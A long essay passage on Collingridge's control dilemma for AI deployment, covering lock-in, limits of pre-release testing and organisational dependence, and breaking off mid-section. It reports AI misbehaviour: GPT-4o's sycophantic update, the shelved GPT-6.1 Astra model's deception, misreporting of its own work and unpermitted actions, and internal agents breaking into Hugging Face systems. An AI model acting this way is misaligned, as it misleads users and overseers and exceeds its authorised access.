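# Testing AI systems in real use while keeping the ability to change them

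## The dilemma: early changes are uninformed, late changes are costly

Developers of AI systems find some faults only after people have begun to use a system for real work. But use also makes the system harder to change, because people form habits around it and firms connect other software to it and sign contracts for it. This tension between learning from use and staying able to make changes is older than AI, as a small piece of software shows.

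Make builds programs from their source files, following rules that a programmer writes in a text file. Stuart Feldman wrote it over a weekend and rewrote it the next weekend. Each command in the text file has to begin with a tab character, which looks like spaces on the screen, so a file can look right and still fail. Feldman chose the tab because he was having trouble with Lex, another new tool, and wanted a pattern simple enough to work. *Tabs and Makefile* (Stillwell, 2015) includes an email in which Feldman explains why he never changed it. Within a few weeks a dozen friends were using Make, and although he knew the tab was a bad idea, he did not want to disrupt them. "So instead I wrought havoc on tens of millions," he wrote. Fixing it in the first two weeks would have taken some of his own time, but fixing it later would have broken files that strangers all over the world relied on.

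### Collingridge's two problems

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. Someone must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and someone must be able to change it to avoid them. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology but know too little about its consequences to justify controlling it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The early difficulty is now called the information problem, and the later one is called the power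 problem.

Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time Collingridge wrote, people knew about these harms, but cars had become very hard to change. On Croy's reading, this is because developed technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, puts more weight on political resistance from groups that gain an interest in keeping a technology once it is widely used.

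He studied mostly large technologies. Besides the car, his cases included nuclear power, system-built high-rise blocks, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. According to Genus and Stirling, he recognised an inflexible technology by its long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The data centres behind a language model fit this description, and *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes how such long-lived and expensive assets create inertia. A model that runs on its developer's own servers does not fit it very well, because the developer can replace the model for every user in a day.

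Make suggests that the dilemma can carry over. It had none of the four features and still became hard to change within weeks, because other people's files depended on it. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, adds that late changes reduce users' acceptance as well as costing money, since users have by then built social practices around the technology. So for AI the case has to rest much more on dependence and habit than on size. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?*, argue that AI makes the dilemma worse, because organisations deploy it continuously in critical sectors and may recognise the harm only after much of it has happened. That is plausible, though a developer who ships changes every week also has a chance every week to correct something.

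The strength of the dilemma is disputed. Taken literally, it would make control impossible, which the historical record contradicts. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often came late and then caught up. For example, manufacturers put millions of high-polluting cars on the road before anyone began to reduce emissions, but cars did become cleaner. Regulators did best where the mechanism of harm was familiar, even if the technology was new, since a new engine still burns fuel according to ordinary chemistry. They had more trouble where the harm depended on how people responded to an innovation, and where the technology was diffuse and weakly defined. Both are true of a general-purpose language model. The article adds that catching up late works only if the damage done in the meantime does not become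 irreversible.

Croy raises a different objection, that prediction comes in degrees. He argues that the electric car of 1990 was far easier to forecast than the petrol car of 1908 because so much was already known about cars. In a related criticism, Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, say that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". Both points matter for AI, where a new model usually resembles the one before it and developers can learn something about the new model from experience with the old one.

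Rules that governments make early, with limited knowledge, can also outlive their usefulness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by a panel of more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too soon may entrench interventions that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Acting too soon can therefore make the policy hard to change, whereas Collingridge worried about the technology.

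### Deployment, entrenchment and lock-in

Deployment means putting a system into use for real tasks, whether the users are the developer's own staff, selected customers or the public. Pre-release testing means all evaluation done before anyone relies on the system's output. A company whose engineers use an unannounced model in their daily work has therefore already deployed it, and can begin to depend on it at that stage.

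Entrenchment is the process by which a system becomes harder to change or remove as people use it. A system can be more or less entrenched. An entrenched system may also become locked in, which means that it stays in place even though its users or overseers know that another choice would be better. *Expert Assessment* uses a stricter definition, under which lock-in occurs only when a past choice makes the alternatives effectively inaccessible. The looser definition is more useful for software, because an alternative nearly always exists and what needs explaining is why nobody switches to it.

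Part of the answer is that users are waiting for each other. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts a formula from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied how technologies become locked in, to people who hand their work to an AI system:

$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r\,n_A$$

Here $U_A$ is the payoff to one user of option A when $n_A$ people have adopted it. $P_A$ is the rate at which A gives good results, $C_A$ is the cost of getting them, and $r$ is what each further adopter adds to everyone's payoff, for instance through shared tools and know-how. The paper itself adds that $P_A$ falls beyond some threshold of adoption, because undetected errors spread while people lose the skill to catch them. One more adopter changes the payoff by $P_A'/C_A + r$. As long as $r$ exceeds the loss in the first term, A becomes more attractive to each user even as its results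 get worse.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this turns into lock-in. Let $C$ be 1 and $r$ be 0.001 for both A and a rival, B. Suppose that A has 400 users and its success rate has fallen to 0.7, so each user gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. B has no users yet and a steady success rate of 0.9. A user who moved to B alone would get only about 0.9, but if all 400 moved together, each would get 1.3. Even if every user knows this, they may all stay with A because none of them gains by moving alone. How large $r$ is for a real AI system would have to be measured, and it may be close to zero for a user who works alone.

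A system is entrenched to the extent that other things would have to change if it did, and the number of users is a poor guide to that. A chat assistant may have many millions of users and still be hardly entrenched, because they ask it only the odd question and could switch to a rival tomorrow with no loss. A model that three people in an insurance office have built into claims handling may be very hard to remove if the staff who knew the old procedure have left. Make had only about a dozen users when Feldman decided that it was too late to change it.

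### What iterative deployment answers

The best-known case for putting AI systems into use early comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Its policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release successive systems, learn from their use, and apply the lessons before releasing stronger ones. The company has restated the policy several times, changing the emphasis.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives the most concrete version of this argument. In June 2020 the company began letting outside developers build on its models, including GPT-3, through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Its staff had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018 and were watching mainly for political influence operations. They later stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including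 spamming people about dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. They had also capped the length of the model's outputs because they thought long misleading articles were the main danger, but a pilot study indicated that such caps had little effect on violations. Although this is a developer's account of its own policy, it is decent evidence that developers learn things from real use that they would not have foreseen, since the people who guessed wrong had worked on the question for years.

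A year later, OpenAI made the argument more generally. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that society needs time to adjust to more capable systems. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) discusses AI that is generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to deploy weaker versions first so that people would have more than one chance to get the strongest one right, and could work out what they wanted while the stakes were still fairly low.

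OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases the case for deployment on powerful AI arriving gradually. If it arrives as a series of increasingly useful systems, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment helps safety. If it arrived in one sudden jump, developers would learn little about it from today's systems, and caution would mean holding those systems back, as OpenAI at first did with GPT-2. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, still counts this policy of learning through deployment among the most important things the company has figured out.

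All of this is a reasonable reply to the information problem, but the statements contain very little about the power problem. In 2023 OpenAI called for public standards on when to pull a model from production use, and in 2025 it wrote of fail-safes that would let humans deactivate a system's capabilities. These proposals concern the authority or the technical means to switch a system off, but they don't address how switching it off would harm the people and firms who had come to rely on it, or how those users would press to keep it running.

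In places the policy even recommends practices that cause entrenchment. OpenAI offered its models through an API so that developers could build them into their own apps, and gave as a reason that this let it monitor misuse and act on it. The API does allow this, but developers may also have to rework their apps when the model changes. Altman writes that society should "integrate" each new level of capability and that society and technology "co-evolve", but co-evolution with society is also how the car became so hard to alter.

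OpenAI could argue that the lessons are meant for the next system. If a better model replaces the current one within months, it hardly matters that the current one is hard to fix. This defence is weaker if users refuse to switch, or if the fault lies in an entrenched way of working that carries over to every later model, rather than in the model itself.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the two problems yield an argument against relying on deployment to find faults:

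1. Some important faults of an AI system show only in real use.
2. Real use causes entrenchment.
3. Entrenchment makes correction costly or unlikely.
4. So the deployment that reveals a fault also hinders its repair.

The first step has support beyond OpenAI's account. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s finding that current evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance, either because test results are inflated or because test settings differ from real conditions. The second and third steps are claims about organisations and people, and how true they are probably varies greatly between kinds of use.

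Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if it takes at least roughly as much use to reveal a fault as to entrench the system. If a hundred users expose a fault in a week and serious dependence takes a year to form, the developer can fix the fault in time and there is no dilemma. If the fault is rare, or builds up slowly in people who use the system every day, dependence may well form first. Much of the disagreement about early deployment is about whether faults appear faster than dependence forms.

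There are four ways to challenge the argument. Better pre-release testing would weaken the first premise by finding faults before anyone depends on the system. Developers and their customers might also weaken the second by building and buying systems in ways that create less dependence. Reversibility bears on the third premise, and Collingridge himself favored it, advising people to choose technologies whose mistakes they can discover and correct cheaply. Staged release is compatible with all three premises but challenges the hidden assumption about amounts. A developer widens access step by step, hoping that faults appear while few people rely on the system. Of the four, better testing would help most if it worked, because the developer could repair faults before release at no cost to anyone else.

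## What testing before release can and cannot show

Better testing would remove the dilemma if it could find the important faults before anyone relied on a system. Whether testing can find a fault depends on why the fault is hidden. Some faults are too rare to appear in the number of conversations testers can run, and some depend on how ordinary people use a system, which testers seldom imitate well. Other effects take months to develop in each user, or arise only when a large share of a population uses the same system. Developers can find more of the rare faults by running more tests, but this doesn't help with effects that take months to develop.

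### Rare faults

Suppose that a fault occurs with probability $q$ in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance that one conversation goes by without it is $1-q$, and the chance that $n$ conversations all go by without it is $(1-q)^n$. So the chance that testers meet the fault at least once is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If a fault occurs once in a million conversations, a developer who runs 100,000 test conversations has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it ($1-0.999999^{100{,}000}$). For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs with probability $q$ per conversation, the developer needs $\ln(0.05)/\ln(1-q)$ conversations, which is very nearly $3/q$ when $q$ is small. For the one-in-a-million fault, that is about three million conversations. A service with five billion conversations a week handles that many in about six minutes, and the fault will occur in it about 5,000 times a week.

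Users who meet a fault may not notice it. If they recognise and report it only once in every hundred times it happens, the effective rate is $q/100$, and a 95% chance of a report takes 300 million conversations, which is still only ten hours of traffic. But if the fault is a plausible wrong answer that users cannot check, the reporting rate may be close to zero, and then heavy traffic mostly means that the fault harms more people.

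The formula also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. Testers can find a fault in fewer conversations by targeting the kind where they suspect it arises. If they suspect long conversations about medication, they can write thousands of those, and if one in a thousand goes wrong, 3,000 should be enough to find it. Red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, works this way. It depends on guessing well where to look, and OpenAI's staff had guessed badly about how GPT-3 would be misused.

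Developers of self-driving cars faced the same statistical problem. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. It used the formula above in the form $C = 1-R^n$, where $R$ is the probability of driving one mile without a failure and $C$ is the confidence that $n$ miles without a failure provide. At the time, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years.

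That is a minimum, since it assumes perfect driving. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would require observing $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or about 96, deaths. If the cars killed people at about the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety with respect to deaths before the cars went on sale. For injuries, which are about seventy times as common, a few million miles might be enough.

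Both parts of that forecast have held up. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Although Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, it still gives no separate result for deaths because it has too few miles for that result to be statistically significant. Before release, Waymo relied on simulation and a structured argument that the risk was acceptable. The statistical evidence came later, from miles driven by the working taxi service.

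The evidence also covers only the conditions in which the cars drive. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo notes that its cities get no appreciable snow. The company also pools the miles from many software releases, because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. This last problem is much smaller for a large chat service, which can gather three million conversations on a new model in a morning, than for a hospital with 30,000 patients a year. The hospital would need about ten years to find, with 95% confidence, a fault that affects one patient in 100,000, and it would probably have changed the software several times by then.

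### Real people and real patients

A test can miss even a very common fault if it leaves out the people who will use the system. A randomised trial of medical advice, which the University of Oxford (2026) announced in February, suggests how large the gap between such a test and real use can be. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who feels constantly exhausted. The trial had 1,298 participants, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. Each had to work out what was wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports that the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, most of whom used a search engine.

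CancerConnect's *Are AI Chatbots Safe for Medical Advice?* reports that the models alone identified a likely condition in about 95% of cases and recommended the right level of care in more than half. People who worked through the same scenarios with a model's help named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action less than 45% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they did worse at naming a condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people using search engines named a relevant condition more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

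The models' knowledge was lost in the conversation because participants often did not know what information to provide and could not tell the good advice in the replies from the poor. A medical benchmark that gives the model a complete case written by a doctor does not test whether people can do either of these things. The participants were acting, and a person who really has the headache may describe it better, or may be too frightened to describe it well. The models also date from 2024, but they already had the knowledge to answer nearly all the cases, so a later model with only more medical knowledge would not have helped these participants much more.

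This trial counts somewhat against the premise that some faults show only in real use. The researchers needed real people, but they didn't need anyone to rely on the advice. They found the fault using about 1,300 volunteers and a set of written scenarios. GPT-4o had been available to the public since May 2024, but a developer could have run the same trial before releasing it.

Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software more than half of American hospitals use, tested its sepsis predictor against the wrong thing. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. Epic released the model, which scores each patient's risk, in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher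 than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing would get 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It caught only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had overlooked, the patients for whom an alert would have been most useful.

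Much of the difference came from how each side defined the right answer. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, attributed the disagreement to the definition and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

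Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it during 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, a clear improvement on the first version's 0.65 to 0.84. It still raises many false alarms, and staff have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that will begin within the next twelve hours. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic replaced it.

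No central test could have shown a given hospital how well the model would work there. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Each hospital therefore needed to test the model on its own patients, which it could have done before any alert reached a nurse by computing the scores and comparing them with the records. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without any validation of their own. The fault became known through use mostly because nobody had looked for it sooner.

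### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, got through the company's tests. The update made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The problem began in training. To adjust a model's behaviour, OpenAI has it write responses, scores them with a set of reward signals, and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial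 by itself. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The updated model then went through four kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations, in which the company runs the model on fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
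- Spot checks by experienced staff, who talk with the model at length to get a feel for it. Some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about the change in tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch but dealt mainly with harm done by malicious users and with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. Tests for hallucination and deception existed, but the company used them more to track progress than to stop a release.
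- A small A/B test, in which a few users get the new model and the company compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it.

OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers despite the unease of some of its testers. It started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback showed that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

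Finding this fault probably didn't require real use. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, so it is hard to argue that the risk was clear only in hindsight. But OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and began adding some after the rollback. A simple test would be to put the same question to the model from two users with opposite opinions and see whether it agrees with both.

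The A/B test is more troubling because it involved real use, on a small scale, and its result was still misleading. It relied partly on thumbs ratings, which were also among the signals that had pushed the model towards flattery. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval. A larger A/B test with the same measures would have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

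OpenAI writes, however, that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before. It could hardly have learned this from a test set, so it needed real use to see how much the fault mattered, even if testing could have found the fault itself. The full release also exposed the problem within about three days, before people could have built much on the new version, which helps to explain why the rollback was easy. OpenAI met far more resistance when it later withdrew GPT-4o altogether.

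### Substitutes for live use

Developers have several ways to get closer to real use without anyone depending on the result. The easiest is to replay past traffic, which means sending users' messages from logged conversations with the old model to the new one and comparing the answers. The messages are real and appear in their true proportions, including odd ones that no tester would think of. Replay would very likely have shown that the updated GPT-4o agreed with people more than its predecessor did, if someone had scored the answers for agreement.

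Replaying logged conversations with a new model cannot show how users would react to it. Once the new model gives a different first answer, the user's logged second message is a reply to something the new model never wrote. Replay will therefore often miss faults that build up over many exchanges, as when a model and a user talk each other into a strange belief. Old logs also contain only what people thought worth asking the old model, and people will ask a more capable model for different things.

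Fatal crashes are so rare that testers could drive hundreds of millions of miles before encountering one. Waymo has used a form of replay that partly avoids this problem. Its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put their own system into the simulation. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the car that had started the trouble, and 82% when it replaced the other car. But because these crashes involved only human drivers, replaying them will not reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

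A second method is to run the new system silently beside the old one. It receives the same live inputs, but nobody sees its output, and the developer later compares its answers with what happened. This works well for prediction tools. For example, a hospital can record a tool's sepsis scores for some months and check them against which patients developed sepsis. It works less well for a chat assistant, because nobody reads the replies and the developer cannot observe whether they would mislead users. For an agent that sends emails or edits files, the developer has to simulate the consequences of each action.

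After the four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study switched to the second version of Epic's model, they kept the first version computing scores silently in the background, so the two could be compared on the same patients. But the second version was live, and its alerts may have led clinicians to order more antibiotics and cultures. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis, which is some reassurance. They write that running both versions silently at once would have been ideal, but was not feasible because the hospitals depended on the models for clinical care. Dependence on a system can therefore make it hard to test well, as well as hard to replace.

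Trials with paid participants or volunteers, such as the Oxford trial, show how people react to the system, which replay and silent running do not. But they are too small to reveal rare faults reliably. A trial with 1,298 conversations has about a 73% chance of including a fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations, and about a 0.13% chance of including one that occurs once in a million. Participants also have less at stake than real users, and they stop using the system when the session ends.

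Simulated users would remove the limit on the number of participants if they could be trusted. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a simulated environment for testing assistants, used four language models to play the person carrying out the task. Swapping one model for another changed an assistant's score by at most three tasks out of 36. The scores were also close to those the assistants got with three human participants, which averaged between 21.3% and 42.6% depending on the assistant. These results are encouraging, but three people is a very small sample. The simulated people also followed a protocol for carrying out instructions, which is easier to imitate than what went wrong in the Oxford study, where a simulated patient who listed all the relevant symptoms would have made the medical models look excellent.

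After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases, in which interested users would try a model early and give direct feedback. People in such a preview bring their own tasks and can describe problems in words, which is more informative than an average of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They are presumably keener on new technology than most users, and few of them will be in the middle of a crisis. Strictly speaking, previews and A/B tests are already deployment, but a preview is attractive because few people take part and they can quickly go back to the old model.

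### GPT-6.1 Astra: a fault found before release

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own test results. The model was due in October and meant to carry out harder tasks without human help. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, it did worse than its predecessor in tests of alignment, which assess whether a system does what people intend. It was more deceptive and at times didn't accurately disclose what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

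This is good evidence against the strong form of the first premise. Deceiving users and taking unauthorised actions are among the most important faults an agent can have, and OpenAI found them before it had customers who would miss the model. The faults were evidently common enough for a test of feasible size to show a difference between two models, so the formula is no obstacle to finding them. OpenAI's use of such tests has also changed considerably since GPT-4o. In April 2025 its tests for deception mostly served to track progress, but seventeen months later a poor result on deception helped stop a flagship release. For GPT-6 Astra, the model before this one, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use.

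The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra had a downside, because the model was more capable than earlier ones at finishing long tasks and had improved on what the company calls laziness. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which reprints the Wall Street Journal's text, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and having it persist when a task gets difficult. A developer under more commercial pressure might have made a different decision based on the same test results.

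Testing may not have done this by itself. The release would have followed a summer of incidents with AI agents. In one, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI probably learned what to look for from such incidents. The Hugging Face incident also shows that a test can do harm outside the laboratory, at least when the system being tested can act over the internet. A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

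### Slow effects and effects of scale

None of these methods shows much about the effects of long-term use. A developer can run a million more conversations in a week by paying for more computers, but testing a model with 100,000 people for one day does not show how a year of use affects one person. OpenAI made a similar point about GPT-4o when it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A year-long trial before each release would show these effects, but models are now replaced so quickly that the model would be out of date before the trial ended.

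Before release, a developer can at best look for early signs. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 139 and 111 participants, who solved problems in a game with an AI assistant and later without it. People tended to do better on their own after the assistant explained the current state of the problem, and worse after it simply gave them the next move. A developer could measure how often a model gives users the next step, and treat a rise as a warning that they may lose skill.

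The warning would be weak because these are correlations, and people who were already struggling may have been the ones who asked for the next move. Playing a game is also very different from, say, a junior accountant's second year of working with an assistant. A developer who relied on the warning would have to assume that what happens in a short study continues in the same direction for months, and only months of use could confirm that.

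Ordinary trials can miss effects of scale for a different reason. An A/B test compares people who have the new system with people who do not, and it assumes that what happens to one person does not depend on how many others have it. For example, a job applicant with a good model may write a better cover letter than the competition and get more interviews, so a trial would show a benefit. Once every applicant has the model, all the letters are good, employers stop learning anything from them, and the benefit may disappear. Comparing individual users would not reveal this in advance. Researchers can detect more of these effects by giving a system to whole firms or towns and comparing them with others that go without, but by then many people are using it for real work.

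The first premise is weakest for faults that volunteers, old records or a well-chosen test could have revealed, which include most of the best-documented failures. It is strongest for slow effects and effects of scale. Rare faults fall in between, because in a large service they appear soon after release, when few people depend on the new version. Slow effects appear after people have had time to become dependent. If an accountant loses the ability to check the assistant's work over a year, the firm has had that year to arrange its work around the assistant.

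## How organisations come to depend on a deployed system

Organisations usually come to depend on an AI system without deciding to. Their staff make small, sensible decisions, and after a year or so the system is hard to remove. Suppose a freight company starts using a language model to read suppliers' invoices and choose the customs code for each item. In the first week, a clerk pastes invoices into a chat window and could switch models by opening a different web page.

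### How the cost of switching grows

Over the next few months the clerk learns how to get good answers. The model confuses two kinds of steel fitting, so she adds a warning to her prompt, the instructions she sends with every invoice. It also guesses when an invoice is unclear, so she adds a line telling it to ask. Eventually the prompt has thirty such lines, most correcting a weakness of one model. Another model will have other weaknesses, and some of her corrections may make its answers worse.

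Then the IT department connects the model to the program that files customs declarations. That program needs answers in a fixed format, which another model may not follow exactly. Soon the billing system takes its figures from the declarations, and the sales team uses the billing system to quote prices. Anyone who replaces the model has to test all of this again, and may first have to find out that the sales team depends on it.

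Approvals and contracts make a system harder to replace, for reasons that have little to do with how the model works. If the company's auditors or a regulator approved the arrangement, they will probably want to examine any replacement, even a better one. The supplier may also have given a discount in return for a two-year commitment, and a company that switches early would then pay for two systems for a while.

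The company also trains new clerks on the tool and writes a manual for it. Clerks who could choose a customs code without the tool retire or get out of practice, and the company stops hiring for that skill. If the company later stops trusting the tool, it may have to keep using it anyway, because the staff can no longer do the work by hand while the company looks for a replacement.

These costs determine how bad a fault has to be before the company acts. Let $S$ be the one-off cost of switching, $T$ the number of months for which the company expects to use the replacement, and $f$ the monthly cost to the company of a fault in the present system. If the replacement would be free of the fault but otherwise no better, switching pays only if

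$$fT > S$$

So the company will put up with any fault that costs it less than $S/T$ a month. With invented figures, if switching costs £120,000 and the replacement will last a year, the company will tolerate a fault that costs up to £10,000 a month. If another year of use doubles $S$, it will tolerate a fault twice as costly. Rapid progress in AI can raise the limit further, because a replacement that will soon be out of date has a short $T$. Since $f$ covers only the company's own losses, the company may have little reason to switch if the wrong codes mainly cost its customers money.

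Brian Arthur argued that each new adopter makes a technology more appealing, an effect known as increasing returns, so a small early lead may decide which technology wins. A similar effect inside an organisation helps to explain why $S$ tends to keep growing. Every month of use adds prompts, connections and know-how that work best with the system already in place. A rival then has to be better than the system and everything around it, even if the two were equally good when the organisation chose.

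In the historian Thomas Hughes's theory of technological momentum, a maturing technology gathers trained staff, institutions and invested money, which tend to keep it going. In 1969 he described how German chemical engineers who had learned to make ammonia from hydrogen at high pressure went on to use their skills to make methanol, and then petrol from coal. Staff who are good at building workflows on one AI model may likewise look for more uses for it. But Hughes mostly studied very large systems, such as electricity networks, and a software subscription may gather much less momentum.

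### Claude in the US Defense Department

In 2026 the US Defense Department set out to remove Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, which many of the department's staff used every day. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that Anthropic received its Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

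Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and in February 2026 it was still the only one available there, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. This was the kind of early lead that Arthur described. The Pentagon also had agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, but staff could not yet use their models for classified work. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the military mainly used Claude to search large numbers of intelligence reports for patterns and summarise the findings.

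The department and Anthropic then disagreed over the terms of use. The department said that it must be able to use the technology for all lawful purposes, and that a supplier's restrictions could put troops at risk. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for such warfare, and said existing law was not written to address such surveillance.

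On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to comply. Internal memos then moved that deadline twice (Breaking Defense, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026).

| Order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | six months | 27 August |
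| First memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

The court's order dates the first memo to 5 March, but Reuters, CBS News and Breaking Defense give 6 March. The second memo repeated the first almost word for word and restarted the 180 days, which gave everyone 27 more days.

The first memo already let units ask to keep Claude after the deadline "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026). The work had to be critical to a national security mission, with no viable alternative, and the unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests" and saw the provision as recognition that most suppliers would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic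 from their whole supply chain.

### What made Claude hard to remove

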